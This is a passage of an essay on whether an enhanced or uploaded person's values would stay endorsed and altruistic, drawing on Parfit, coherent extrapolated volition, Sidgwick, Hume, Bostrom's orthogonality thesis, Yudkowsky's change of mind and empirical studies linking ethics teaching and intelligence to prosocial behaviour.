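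The stored doctor can judge some changes well. If the later doctor has given up meat, someone can show the stored doctor the evidence about pigs and let her decide. The later doctor's more advanced plans are harder for her to judge. If she rejects everything she doesn't understand, the later doctor can act only on plans the stored doctor can follow, which defeats much of the purpose of the enhancement. If she takes the reasoning on trust, she isn't judging it. Enhancing her until she can follow it would change her too.

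Yudkowsky and another reader joked about this in their replies to Armstrong. In the joke, a man tells an AI that the story shows how values should not develop. The AI asks him to identify the first forbidden step and state the rule against it. He says he isn't smart enough and asks the AI to make him a little smarter. The AI agrees and asks him for the rule that separates safe upgrades from unsafe ones.

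An early judge can still recognise some outcomes without understanding how they came about. The stored doctor doesn't need advanced reasoning to see that the hospital has closed and the patients are dead. So she is probably a useful guard against catastrophe, as long as someone tells her honestly what has happened.

The earlier doctor is a less useful judge when the later doctor is right but shocks her. One of Armstrong's readers imagined an eighteenth-century white man who refuses to support rights for black people because the same reasons would lead to rights for women, and he would have been right about where they led. Another reader noted that a profoundly racist judge would never approve a less racist successor. This reader proposed a compromise in which a person's values may move two or three steps beyond what he can now accept, and his improved self may raise the limit later. But that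 brings back Gandhi's problem, because the altered person again decides how much more to change.

### The Russian nobleman

All of this assumes that people can tell an endorsed change from drift, which is hard to do in a real life.

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife's consent can revoke. He asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her to regard the man who asks for her consent as a "corrupted later self", and his younger self as no longer existing. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document.

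Ordinarily, the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. Parfit gives the example of a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to ignore any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. There are exceptions for people whose judgment is clouded, such as a smoker who begs for the cigarettes he asked his friends to withhold. But the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly. If his wife keeps her promise, she must believe that she owes it to the young man she married, and that her husband is in some sense no longer him. Parfit finds this belief natural. On his account, personal identity consists largely of connections such as memory, character and intention, which weaken gradually, so it can make sense to speak of earlier and later selves.

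The doctor could set up something similar at step zero, with her friends in the wife's place. But Simon Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, points out that if twenty years can turn the husband into a new self, they can do the same to the wife, and on Parfit's own principles a new self is not bound by the old one's promise. Even if both have changed only partly, her obligation has weakened, and the husband, who keeps many of his memories and traits, still has some right to release her. Beck also objects that the young man was giving away property that would belong to his later self, although Parfit holds that nobody can bind another person by a promise. These objections are partly legal puzzles, but the first is also a practical problem for the doctor. In twenty years her friends will have new loyalties, and their admiration for her may be stronger than their memory of who she was.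 If she runs at a thousand times normal speed, they will hardly age during one of her decades, but they will see very little of how she changed.

The example doesn't show whether the older man is corrupt. He may have grown fond of his income. Or he may have seen a neighbour give land to peasants who lost it to moneylenders within five years, and now want to keep his own estate in trust for the peasants instead. The young man would call the first change corruption, but he might accept the second if he had time to hear the reasons. The document applies equally to both, and a promise strong enough to prevent drift will also prevent a good deal of learning.

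Some learning can't be conveyed to an earlier self by giving reasons. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative when it teaches a person something she could not have known beforehand and also changes what she cares about. Her best-known example is having a child. A childless woman can read about parenthood for years without learning how it will feel to her or what she will want afterwards. One of Armstrong's readers made a related point, that values often come from experience and people can only partly work out the effect of experiences they haven't had. The doctor's step fifty, when she first observes her own motives directly, looks like a transformative experience. If so, the stored doctor may not be able to endorse or reject it from an explanation alone.

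### What she would want if she knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives a more precise account of endorsement, as part of a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should aim at on humanity's behalf. It begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky extends this idea to what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together.

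He also grades these imagined wishes by their distance from the present person. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree once someone explained the wish. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument before it became obvious in hindsight. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible. For the doctor, giving up meat is a short or medium distance away. What she wants at step one hundred may be a long distance away, and then we can't tell whether she would endorse the change, because that depends on what she would accept if she understood the reasons, and she can't understand them.

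Yudkowsky wants distant selves to have more power to forbid than to command. He argues that if our far-future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody can now grasp, we shouldn't fill our lives with it, but we probably should stop people from destroying it. Under this rule, an enhanced doctor who couldn't explain her reasons might be allowed to stop a project but not to start one. That would prevent many disasters but not all, since vetoing a vaccine can also kill people.

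He is stricter about what humans may do for one another. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, other people must accept his decision, because people are bad at predicting each other's wishes and too inclined to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. The doctor will have inherited that inclination. By step one hundred she may predict her patients' wishes much better than any ordinary person could, and she will be tempted to conclude that the rule no longer applies.

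The phrase about being more the people we wished we were raises a different problem. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, though he believes he has good reasons. Fred also thinks hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of what Fred wants at a medium distance. That seems right, but it depends on altering one of Fred's feelings and seeing what he wants afterwards. If his sympathy were removed in the same way, he could stop caring about Steve. Only the first change is legitimate, because it is the one Fred himself wishes for.

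The doctor had such a wish, to stop lying awake after a bad night, and at step forty the engineers granted it. Judged by who she wanted to be, this looked like growth. It would count as drift only if the earlier doctor would have refused the change had she understood what it would do to her concern for the dying. At the time no one, including her, knew whether she would have.

### Is there a neutral judge?

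The doctor at step zero and the doctor at step one hundred each favour their own values, so neither is an impartial judge. An idealised doctor, who knows all the facts and has thought for as long as she likes, sounds more impartial. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) examines the view that what someone should value depends on what an idealised version of them would value. He had been inclined to accept it, but he lists indeterminacy and circularity among its problems. The doctor's case is indeterminate because one idealised version of her might spend a century reading philosophy, another might spend it on the wards, and the two might end up disagreeing. It is circular because she could only choose between them by using values she already has. Carlsmith concludes that people can't forever aim to become whatever an ideal self would be, and have to create themselves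 instead. That may be sound advice for the doctor, but it won't reassure people who will have to live with the person she becomes.

Idealisation might matter less if nearly everyone's values improved under it. The 2026 essay *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* (CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition) argues that they would. It claims that much of dictators' apparent evil comes from what they must do to stay in power, and that with unlimited knowledge and security even Putin would probably want a world full of flourishing people. One reader replied that plenty of people enjoy cruelty for its own sake. A religious zealot may also want sinners to suffer because God wants it, and still want it after losing his faith because their suffering has become part of his picture of a just world. The essay states over 90% confidence in its conclusion about Putin, while this reader would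 rate Putin's control of a superhuman AI as worse than extinction. Neither has any data on what people want after unlimited reflection. But the zealot example shows how a person could fully endorse a change in their values, or a refusal to change, and still be terrible for others.

Agreement between independent judges would be better evidence than any one judge's approval. Suppose many different people go through enhancement and nearly all come to hold the same few values. They may have found good reasons that anyone would accept, but Armstrong noted that if a process has only a few possible end points, the outcome depends more on the process than on where people started. To help tell these explanations apart, the laboratory could use a different method of enhancement. Shared reasons should still lead people to similar values, while side effects of the engineering should change with the method.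 Agreement across methods could still reflect mistakes that humans share, since everyone involved began as a human, but it would make simple damage a much less likely explanation.

The doctor's patients can object to what she does from their own standpoint, without needing a neutral one. Someone could give the doctor at step zero a fair and patient argument that people a thousand years from now matter as much as anyone alive, and she could accept it with all its consequences. If she then closed the hospital at step one hundred to pay for those people's future, her values would have changed only in ways her earlier self endorsed, but her patients would be no safer for it.

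## Does better reasoning lead to greater concern for others?

By step one hundred, the doctor will find arguments about whose welfare counts without other people's help, including some she couldn't have understood before. If good arguments tend to widen people's concern, she should end up more altruistic than she began, and small losses of altruism along the way would matter less because she could reason her way back.

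Rationalists about morality think we can use reason to work out what to aim at as well as how to get it, so a better reasoner should tend to have better aims. Followers of Hume think reasoning only helps us learn the facts and get what we already want. They would expect the enhanced doctor to pursue her aims more skilfully, whatever they were.

Even if the rationalists are right about what is reasonable, her patients need her to act on that conclusion. She might not, just as many people know they should save for old age but don't.

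### Sidgwick's tie

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that a few moral principles are self-evident to anyone who reflects on them carefully. One is that no person's good matters more than anyone else's from the point of view of the universe. If the doctor has a headache and a stranger abroad has one just like it, the doctor's isn't worse just because it is hers. She notices it more only because she is the one who has it. Sidgwick thought that a rational being should therefore aim at good in general, not only at her own share of it.

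But Sidgwick found it just as reasonable for a person to put her own happiness first. Andes (2019) explains in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology* that Sidgwick's method of relying on rational intuitions seems to support both egoism and utilitarianism. Egoists hold that our only reason to do anything is to maximize our own good, while utilitarians hold that it is to maximize well-being overall. The two conflict whenever helping others would leave the helper worse off. Sidgwick called this the dualism of practical reason and never resolved it. If he was right, the doctor could reason perfectly and still have to choose between her patients and herself.

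In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer, also a utilitarian, suggested how reasoning might widen concern for others in practice. People who live in groups have to justify their conduct to one another. "Because it's good for me" persuades nobody else, so they have to give reasons that would apply to anyone in the same position. Sooner or later somebody asks why those reasons should stop at the edge of the group, and often there is no good answer. Singer compares starting to reason to stepping onto an escalator, which may carry people further than they meant to go. He illustrates this with a story about Thomas Hobbes, who came across a theorem in Euclid that he thought impossible, traced the proof back step by step and had to accept it.

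But Hobbes lost nothing by accepting the theorem, whereas the doctor might have to give up most of her salary if she accepted that strangers matter as much as she does. Singer's account also starts with people who need one another's agreement. By step one hundred, the doctor doesn't need anyone's agreement, so if she still justified herself, it would have to be out of habit or because she cared about having good reasons.

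### Can evolution break the tie?

*The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2012) tries to settle Sidgwick's problem in favour of impartiality. It uses a debunking argument, which undermines a belief by showing that people would hold it whether or not it was true. The philosopher Sharon Street had used such an argument against objective moral truth in general. She argued that our moral beliefs have evolved, and that if evolution had no tendency to favour true ones, most of them are unjustified. If it did, defenders of objective moral truth have to explain how believing moral truths helped our ancestors survive.

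De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that this threatens some moral beliefs much more than others. Parents who favoured their own children left more descendants, so we would feel that we owe our children more whether or not we do. Valuing a distant stranger as much as oneself gave our ancestors no advantage, so the belief that we should do so must have another source, and they propose reason. Evolution favoured a general ability to reason because it was useful, and people can use that ability to discover truths that never helped anyone survive, such as those of higher mathematics.

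Darwin suggested that if people had evolved to live like hive bees, mothers would think it their duty to kill their fertile daughters. Sidgwick thought this might cast doubt on everyday moral rules but not on the abstract principle of impartial benevolence, since a bee that could reason well could still work out that one bee's suffering matters as much as another's.

If this is right, the doctor's preference for herself and the people close to her should weaken as she learns where her feelings come from, but her concern for people in general should survive.

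The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp reviews de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument, and his own objections to it, in a 2025 article that shares their paper's title, *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. Crisp points out that evolution favours people who care about themselves and their families. That isn't egoism, since an egoist would neglect her children whenever that benefited her. If impartial benevolence escapes debunking because it is too pure for evolution to have favoured it, so does egoism, and Sidgwick's tie between the two remains. An egoist can add that a belief may be both useful and true, as 7 + 5 = 12 is. Sidgwick also claimed that it is "certainly not" self-evident that we owe more to our own children than to others we could help as much. Crisp suspects that the vast majority of rational people would reject such extreme impartiality.

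Other critics have argued that if an evolutionary explanation discredits a mother's belief that she owes her children more, it should also discredit the belief that suffering is bad. Evolution explains that belief too, because animals that mind pain avoid injury. An impartial doctor would then have no reason to relieve anyone's pain. Any defense of the belief about suffering would probably also work for the mother's belief. This objection seems stronger than the one about egoism, because few utilitarians could give up the belief that suffering is bad.

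Crisp has nevertheless moved towards impartiality. He imagines one planet whose inhabitants sacrifice things of value for no reason, and another whose inhabitants willingly sacrifice their own good for others, regardless of who benefits. He finds it easier to doubt the rationality of the first group. He also thinks egoism relies on an ordinary idea of personal identity that Parfit's work has made less secure. But he grants that an egoist could accept Parfit's account and just want her own connected series of experiences to go as well as possible.

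Crisp now finds it undeniable that, other things being equal, there is a reason to produce more happiness overall rather than less. This is a weak principle. A very selfish doctor could accept it and seldom act on it, because helping someone usually takes up an evening or costs her money, so other things are hardly ever equal. The moral truth that an enhanced mind is most likely to discover might therefore make little difference to how that mind acts.

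Treating everyone equally also doesn't require caring about them. Someone could accept that her own headache is no more important than a stranger's and conclude that neither matters. Impartiality leads to altruism only if she already thinks somebody's good is worth pursuing. The doctor does think this, so equal treatment would extend a concern she already has. If step forty had left her indifferent, she could treat everyone equally by helping no one.

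### Hume's finger

Hume would have expected this gap between reasoning well and caring about others. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, or to choose one's own ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest discomfort. Both preferences would be strange, but neither involves a factual mistake, and Hume thought reason could correct only factual mistakes.

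On this theory, someone who believes that an act would be good also needs a desire before she will do it. Suppose the doctor reads an article saying that a cheap drug would save 500 children in another country. She sends money because she already cares about children. A colleague who doesn't care about them could understand the article equally well but only use it to win an argument.

Hume thought people naturally sympathise with one another, more strongly with those nearby, and learn to correct for distance when judging someone's character, much as they learn that a faraway house isn't really small. So on his view too, reasoning can widen the doctor's altruism. She already disliked suffering, and when she learned how much a pig can suffer, she extended that dislike to the suffering of pigs and gave up meat.

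Most everyday examples of people becoming kinder through argument fit the rationalist and Humean theories equally well, so they don't settle the dispute. The theories differ in the case of a doctor who has lost all sympathy. A rationalist can hope that she will reason her way back to caring about strangers, while a Humean would expect her to understand every argument and still not care about them.

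### What Bostrom's thesis leaves open

Writers on AI usually know the Humean side of this dispute as the orthogonality thesis, a name the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A superhuman mind could use that skill to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on a beach. He allows some weak exceptions. For instance, a very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

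The thesis draws support from Hume but doesn't depend on him. Bostrom borrows an example from Parfit, a man who cares about his future normally except that he never minds what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom leaves that open, because the man could be brilliant at planning either way, for example by scheduling all his most painful operations for Tuesdays. Similarly, there might be moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, but a mind could be superb at planning and still be unable to understand them.

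Rationalists can reply that planning is only one use of a general ability to reason, and that it would be odd for a mind to reason well about unfamiliar subjects such as black holes but badly about ethics. Humans evolved to have children, yet some have used the same brains to conclude that they should help strangers instead. This argument gives us some reason to think that minds that become intelligent by learning to reason about everything would understand ethical arguments, but no reason to think they would care about the conclusions.

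The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about which minds are possible, so it doesn't show that an enhanced person would lose her kindness, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. Intelligence and kindness could still go together among actual people, just as tall people tend to have large feet even though a person of any height could in principle have feet of any size. Psychologists have studied directly whether the two traits are related.

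Bostrom treats minds copied from humans as a separate case. Like Chalmers, he thinks they might keep some of their originals' motives even after enhancement, but he warns that uploading or enhancement could easily corrupt those motives. His paper therefore supports the doctor's friends' claim that she isn't a random draw from all possible minds, but it doesn't guarantee what her motives would be at step one hundred.

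He also describes situations in which an agent would deliberately change its own final goals. Someone might want to become a person who is moved by compassion. If the doctor is ashamed of how she treats administrators, enhancement could help her grow more patient with them, and a Humean could say that her reasoning served a wish she already had. But an agent may also drop part of its values to save storage or processing, if that part takes a lot of memory and will almost never affect a decision. An upload who was short of memory, and expected never to deal with biological humans again, might sensibly delete her detailed concern for them.

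### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In 1999, Yudkowsky expressed an early version of the rationalist hope when he told den Otter that altruism is the default state of intelligence and that selfishness "takes *work*". His reasoning was close to Sidgwick's. A selfish mind has to treat one person as special, but he had never heard a good reason for doing so, and a picture of the world without such a person is simpler. He also expected a superintelligence to lose love, honor and the other emotions that make humans cooperate, so even a mind that was altruistic in his sense could have been a cold ruler.

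He later described how he had come to believe this in a series of essays from around 2008. As a teenager he had built his own moral code by thinking hard, and in *My Childhood Death Spiral* he recalls finding it obvious that intelligence had a great deal to do with being good. His example was that nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma to a chimpanzee. In that game, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. He also thought that self-awareness helped people to be good, and that understanding oneself took intelligence. When someone asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he dismissed the question as denial.

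In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes an argument he held by 1997 for building a smarter-than-human mind as fast as possible. If life has no meaning, he reasoned, nothing anyone does matters, so we can ignore that possibility. If it has one, humans have failed to find it, so we need a smarter mind to find it for us. He thought anyone who worried that this mind might kill everyone was claiming either that killing everyone was right or that nothing was right. He eventually realized he had assumed that any mind that worked out what it should do would necessarily do it.

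Yudkowsky's first doubt arose in 2000 and looked minor. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* he remembers realizing that some people might prefer that an AI not kill them even if life was meaningless. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was paying for his work. Yudkowsky felt he owed Atkins a project Atkins wouldn't regret funding, so he began to work out how to give an AI a backup morality, and for the first time he had to think about morality in enough detail to program it.

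He gave up the old view slowly. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, having a backup plan let him admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%, without changing much else. In 2002 he still thought his original plan might have worked. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he says he finally gave up the old view while writing a science-fiction story about a device that forces events towards a particular outcome without thinking. He compared the device with natural selection and human intelligence, and came to see all three as processes that narrow the future to a small range of possibilities. Nothing about such a process determines which range. He concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything it could reach into useless tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

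Yudkowsky's change of mind is one person's experience, so it is weak evidence about whether intelligence makes people good, especially as he was reconstructing it years later and wasn't sure of the order of events. As a teenager who already wanted to serve other people, he had noticed that intelligence helped him work out how to be good, and he mistakenly inferred that it would do the same for any mind. Dropping that inference didn't undermine his observation about himself, which is the part relevant to the doctor. In the comments on the essay, a reader called Roko objected that his own mind didn't work like the optimizer Yudkowsky described. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't regard humans as agents who maximize a fixed measure of value, either. His later view therefore applies less to an enhanced human than to an AI built from scratch.

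### Smarter first, or kinder first?

Bioethicists have debated the same question about enhancing ordinary people. In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu warned that making people more intelligent without also improving their motives would be dangerous. They pointed out that it is much easier to do great harm than great good. Almost anyone with a car could kill several people in the next hour, but few of us will ever have the chance to save that many. As knowledge grows, more people gain the means to cause a catastrophe, and cognitive enhancement would speed this up.

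The warning doesn't depend on intelligence making people worse. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would destroy a city if they knew how. If 10,000 people know how, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of them would do it. If ten million know how, we should expect ten who would. If enhancement also made people kinder, so that only one in two million would do it, we should still expect five.

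Persson and Savulescu concluded that researchers should look urgently for ways to enhance people morally, including biological ones such as drugs. John Harris replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, published in 2011, that the main way to make people morally better is to help them reason better. Much wrongdoing depends on false beliefs, such as those racists typically hold about other groups, and education and clear thinking can correct these beliefs. He also feared that treatments that act directly on people's motives would take away their freedom to do wrong, without which there is no virtue in doing right. Persson and Savulescu answered that people who are naturally more sympathetic are no less free than the rest of us. They also stressed that people often fail to do what they know they should.

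Harris is most persuasive about people whose cruelty rests on a mistake. A blackmailer who understands exactly how frightened his victims are isn't mistaken, and better reasoning would probably help him choose his victims more carefully. The doctor's failings at step zero are only partly due to mistakes. She hasn't thought much about meat, so learning the facts may be enough to change her. But she already knows that the children she reads about are as real as the patient in front of her, and she still does less for them. Harris's remedy should work best at the beginning, when she has the most errors to correct.

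If better moral reasoning is the main thing that makes people better, people who reason about morality for a living should behave better than their colleagues. Researchers can partly check this prediction.

### Ethics professors and their students

Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust spent years comparing professors who specialize in ethics with other professors. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2021) summarizes the results. Ethicists were no better at answering students' emails, keeping in touch with their mothers, returning library books or behaving politely at conferences. They gave no more to charity and were no more likely to donate blood. Ethicists in 1930s Germany were no less likely than other professors to join the Nazi party.

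Philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat was morally bad, but they reported eating it about as often. Reflection seems to have changed their opinions, or drawn people with those opinions into the field, without changing what they ate.

These comparisons count against a strong form of Harris's view, but they leave room for a weaker one. The other professors were also educated and could reason well, so ethicists may have had only a small advantage over them. Ethicists may also copy the people around them, as most of us do. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) credits the philosopher Eddy Nahmias with another suggestion, that any changes philosophy was going to produce in the professors had already happened when they were students.

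Researchers can test students more directly. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, 2013) reviewed the few earlier studies and found no sign that ethics teaching had an overall effect on conduct, but too little data to conclude much. The 2020 experiment by Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer was much larger. Cokelet and Singer expected students who studied the ethics of meat to buy less of it, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

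A study at the University of California, Riverside, covered four large philosophy classes with 1,332 students in all. About half of the students read an article against eating factory-farmed meat and discussed it for fifty minutes. The others did the same with an article by Singer on giving to charity. The researchers then obtained receipts for 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students. Among students who had discussed meat, the share of purchases of $4.99 or more that contained meat fell from 52% before the class to 45% afterwards. Among those who had discussed charity, it stayed at 52%. Almost nobody became a vegetarian, but many students seem to have eaten slightly less meat.

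Schwitzgebel's prediction was wrong, and briefly encountering an argument apparently changed what people did for at least several weeks. But assignment to the groups was only partly random, and all the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians. When the researchers gave students a voucher for a campus restaurant, 10% of each group chose a meal without meat, though too few students used the vouchers to rule out a modest effect. Students' opinions also predicted their purchases poorly. The correlation between thinking factory-farmed meat unethical and buying meat was −0.13, so opinion accounted for less than 2% of the differences in students' meat purchases.

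In the 2021 follow-up, all the students in three classes studied meat, and about half of them also watched a film with footage from factory farms. Their teaching assistants had a range of diets. Meat fell from 30% to 23% of all purchases, while it stayed at about 30% among students who weren't taking the classes. The film made no detectable difference to opinion. The share of students who called factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 35% to 51% with the film and from 37% to 56% without it. Meat fell from 30% to 21% of purchases among those who saw the film and from 30% to 25% among those who didn't. The receipts came from only 113 of these students, so the gap in purchases between the groups could easily be chance. If the gap is real, the article and discussion were enough to change students' opinions, but adding the film further reduced how much meat they bought.

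If engineers improved a doctor's reasoning and reduced her distress, she might come to agree with more moral arguments but be less moved by them. Her friends would hear her make a better case than ever for helping strangers, and would notice a problem only if they looked at what she did.

Meat may also be an unusually easy case. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose it partly because students' opinions were unsettled, and a student who changes their mind can order something else at the next meal. The 2020 students who read Singer on world poverty had a harder argument to act on, because he held that they should give up luxuries to save lives. They ended up less inclined to avoid spending large sums on luxuries than the students who had read about meat, averaging −0.33 against 0.04 on a scale from −3 to 3. They may have resented the challenge, or some may have understood better than the other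 group how much Singer wanted them to give up, since he counts $200 a month on restaurant meals as a luxury.

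## Are more intelligent people more altruistic?

Ethics professors differ from their colleagues mainly in what they studied, so comparing the two groups can't show whether intelligence itself makes people kinder. Economists and psychologists have studied this more directly by comparing people's intelligence test scores with how much they help others. Higher scorers usually give and vote somewhat more, but it is much less clear that they do so because they care more.

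### A million Swedish conscripts

Sweden used to test almost every man's logic, vocabulary, spatial reasoning and technical understanding at 18 or 19, when he was assessed for military service. Elinder and Erixson (2023), in *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, matched the scores of more than 1.2 million men with official records of what they did decades later. The records showed whether a man had given at least 200 kronor (about $20) to an approved charity between 2012 and 2015, whether he had voted in the 2009 European election, and whether his household had owned a car that ran on ethanol, natural gas, biodiesel or electricity.

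Higher scorers did more of all three. Men in the top of the test's nine bands were more than five times as likely to give to charity as men in the bottom band, and more than twice as likely as men in the middle. About 3,200 women who had volunteered for service showed similar patterns for giving and voting, though not clearly for cars.

Researchers usually express such trends in standard deviations, which measure how widely people are spread around the average. On most intelligence tests one standard deviation is 15 points, so someone one standard deviation above average has an IQ of 115 and outscores about 84% of people. In the Swedish records, each extra standard deviation was associated with a 41% higher chance of giving to charity. Only about 17% of the men gave anything, so the rise was 7.1 percentage points. The correlation is about 0.19, so test scores account for less than 4% of the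 differences in who gave. The same calculation gives about 0.26 for voting and 0.05 for cars.

These records would not include the doctor's late evenings with dying patients. They would also leave out anonymous gifts, since the tax agency only knew about donors who had supplied their identity numbers. People can also vote or buy an electric car for selfish reasons, such as lowering their own taxes or saving on fuel. Elinder and Erixson don't claim that any of the three acts is mainly unselfish, and they accept that less intelligent people may help just as much in other ways, such as volunteering.

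In a survey, 581 of the men also described how altruistic they were. Men who scored one standard deviation higher on the intelligence test rated themselves 0.15 standard deviations more altruistic. An earlier survey of many countries by Armin Falk and colleagues found only 0.04, but it used people's opinion of their own maths skills as a rough substitute for an intelligence test.

Some researchers have found no clear link between intelligence and altruism. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) asked 662 people how much money they had given to charity in the past year and how many hours they had volunteered in the past three months. The correlation with IQ was 0.01 for money and −0.06 for hours, and adjusting for income made little difference. A study of that size could easily miss a correlation of 0.05, but it would probably have detected one of 0.19.

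### Is it intelligence, or what comes with it?

More intelligent men tend to have had more intelligent parents, who may have taught them to give to charity. They are also more likely to have grown up in places with little lead in the air. To account for such differences, Elinder and Erixson compared 5,890 pairs of twin brothers, adjusting for an assessment of each man's personality. Among the twins as a whole, each additional standard deviation of intelligence was associated with a 7.6 percentage point higher chance of giving to charity. The difference fell to 4.7 points when brothers were compared with each other. For voting, it fell from 12.9 points to 4.8.

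So much of the original link, though not all, came from things that brothers share. Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025) says that intelligence has a "direct and profound impact" on such behavior, which goes further than the evidence. Twins with different test scores may also differ in health, friends or genes. Elinder and Erixson themselves say that, as far as they know, nobody has found an unbiased way to measure the causal effect of intelligence.

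Money doesn't seem to explain the rest. Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving*, reports that in the published version of the study, education accounted for part of the link but income didn't. If intelligent people give more partly because they spend longer in schools that teach civic duty, then expanding the doctor's memory won't have the same effect, because it won't give her more schooling.

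The researchers didn't adjust for trust. People who trust charities to spend their money well have more reason to donate, and more intelligent people may be more trusting. Greater intelligence could instead make the doctor less trusting. By step eighty, she might see how badly a charity is run and stop giving to it.

Comparisons between people, even twins, also can't show what happens when one person's intelligence changes, which is what the doctor's friends need to know. The nearest evidence comes from a 2011 study by Russell James, cited by Elinder and Erixson, which followed older Americans and found that those whose mental abilities declined gave less to charity. If losing mental ability reduces giving, gaining it may increase giving. But mental decline often comes with illness, medical bills and a relative taking over the person's finances, any of which could reduce donations without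 the person caring less.

### Kind or shrewd?

Laboratory games give researchers more control. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money with a stranger who has no say in the matter. In a public goods game, players can pay into a pot that benefits everyone, including those who pay nothing. Elinder and Erixson list nine studies that compared intelligence with behavior in games like these. More intelligent players were less generous in four of the studies, more generous in three, and no different in two.

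Part of the disagreement may come from whether the players expect to meet again. In one of the four negative studies, by Satoshi Kanazawa and Linus Fontaine in 2013, participants played a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the more intelligent ones betrayed their partners more often. In 2019, Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos had people play the game repeatedly, and groups with high intelligence scores became much better at sustaining cooperation than groups with low scores. The difference was large when players had to weigh an immediate gain against a later loss.

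A purely selfish player could produce both results. Suppose betraying her partner gains her $2 now but loses her $1 in every later round, because the partner stops cooperating. If there is always a 75% chance of another round, she can expect three more on average, so betrayal would cost her $3 and she should cooperate. If there is only one round, she should betray. A more intelligent player is more likely to work this out, and she will look kind or unkind depending on the game.

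By step one hundred, the doctor's dealings with other people have become more like the single round, because they can still thank her or complain but can no longer punish her for treating them badly. An enhanced person who had cooperated because they foresaw punishment would now foresee none, and would have reason to stop.

Researchers have suggested several reasons why intelligent people might help others more. If they help because they better understand what other people need, an uploaded or augmented person should help more as her abilities grow. If they help because they can easily earn back what they give away, she should also help more, since almost nothing would be expensive for her. But in that case, her gifts would reveal little about how much she was willing to sacrifice.

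Kobe Millet and Siegfried Dewitte, whose 2007 study was one of the three positive ones, proposed that generosity advertises intelligence, because only capable people can spare the resources. The doctor wouldn't need to advertise hers once governments were leaving decisions to her. Others have suggested that intelligent people are more generous because they see more clearly that favours are often returned, but she would soon need no favours.

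There is some evidence for the first explanation. PsyPost's *Smarter individuals engage in more prosocial behavior in daily life, study finds* (2020) describes a survey in which empathy and moral identity (the extent to which people think of being moral as part of who they are) helped explain the link between intelligence and everyday helping. The participants reported their own good deeds, so some of this may be self-flattery. If the finding is right, intelligence increases helping by way of empathy. Engineers who made the doctor faster at mathematics might leave her empathy unchanged, in which case she might not become more helpful.

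The link between intelligence and altruism may also depend on whether anyone is watching. PsyPost's *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis* reports a correlation between social class and helping of 0.065 in public settings but only 0.016 in private ones. Both correlations are tiny, and they concern class rather than intelligence. Still, most of what we know about intelligent people's generosity comes from acts that someone else recorded or that they chose to report, and an enhanced person could do a great deal that nobody would see.

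### Crime and manipulation

The evidence looks more favorable to intelligent people when being good means not harming others. Several studies have found that less intelligent people commit more crimes. In 2012 Thomas Frisell, Yudi Pawitan and Niklas Långström compared Swedish men's conscription test scores with their convictions for violent crime. Men with lower scores had more convictions. The difference was smaller between brothers than between unrelated men, but it didn't disappear.

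Intelligent people's lower rate of convictions for violent crime is weak evidence that they are more altruistic. Many violent crimes are impulsive and leave the offender worse off, so a selfish person who thinks ahead will avoid them too, especially if he has a good salary to lose. Conviction records also miss people who are clever enough not to get caught.

Manipulation is closer to what people fear from an uploaded or augmented human. Psychologists use the term "dark triad" for three overlapping traits: narcissism, psychopathy, and Machiavellianism, which is a readiness to manipulate others. In 2013 Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues combined the existing studies and found no consistent relationship between these traits and general intelligence. Intelligent people therefore don't seem to be any more or less manipulative than others, but those who are manipulative will be better at it.

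### Five standard deviations

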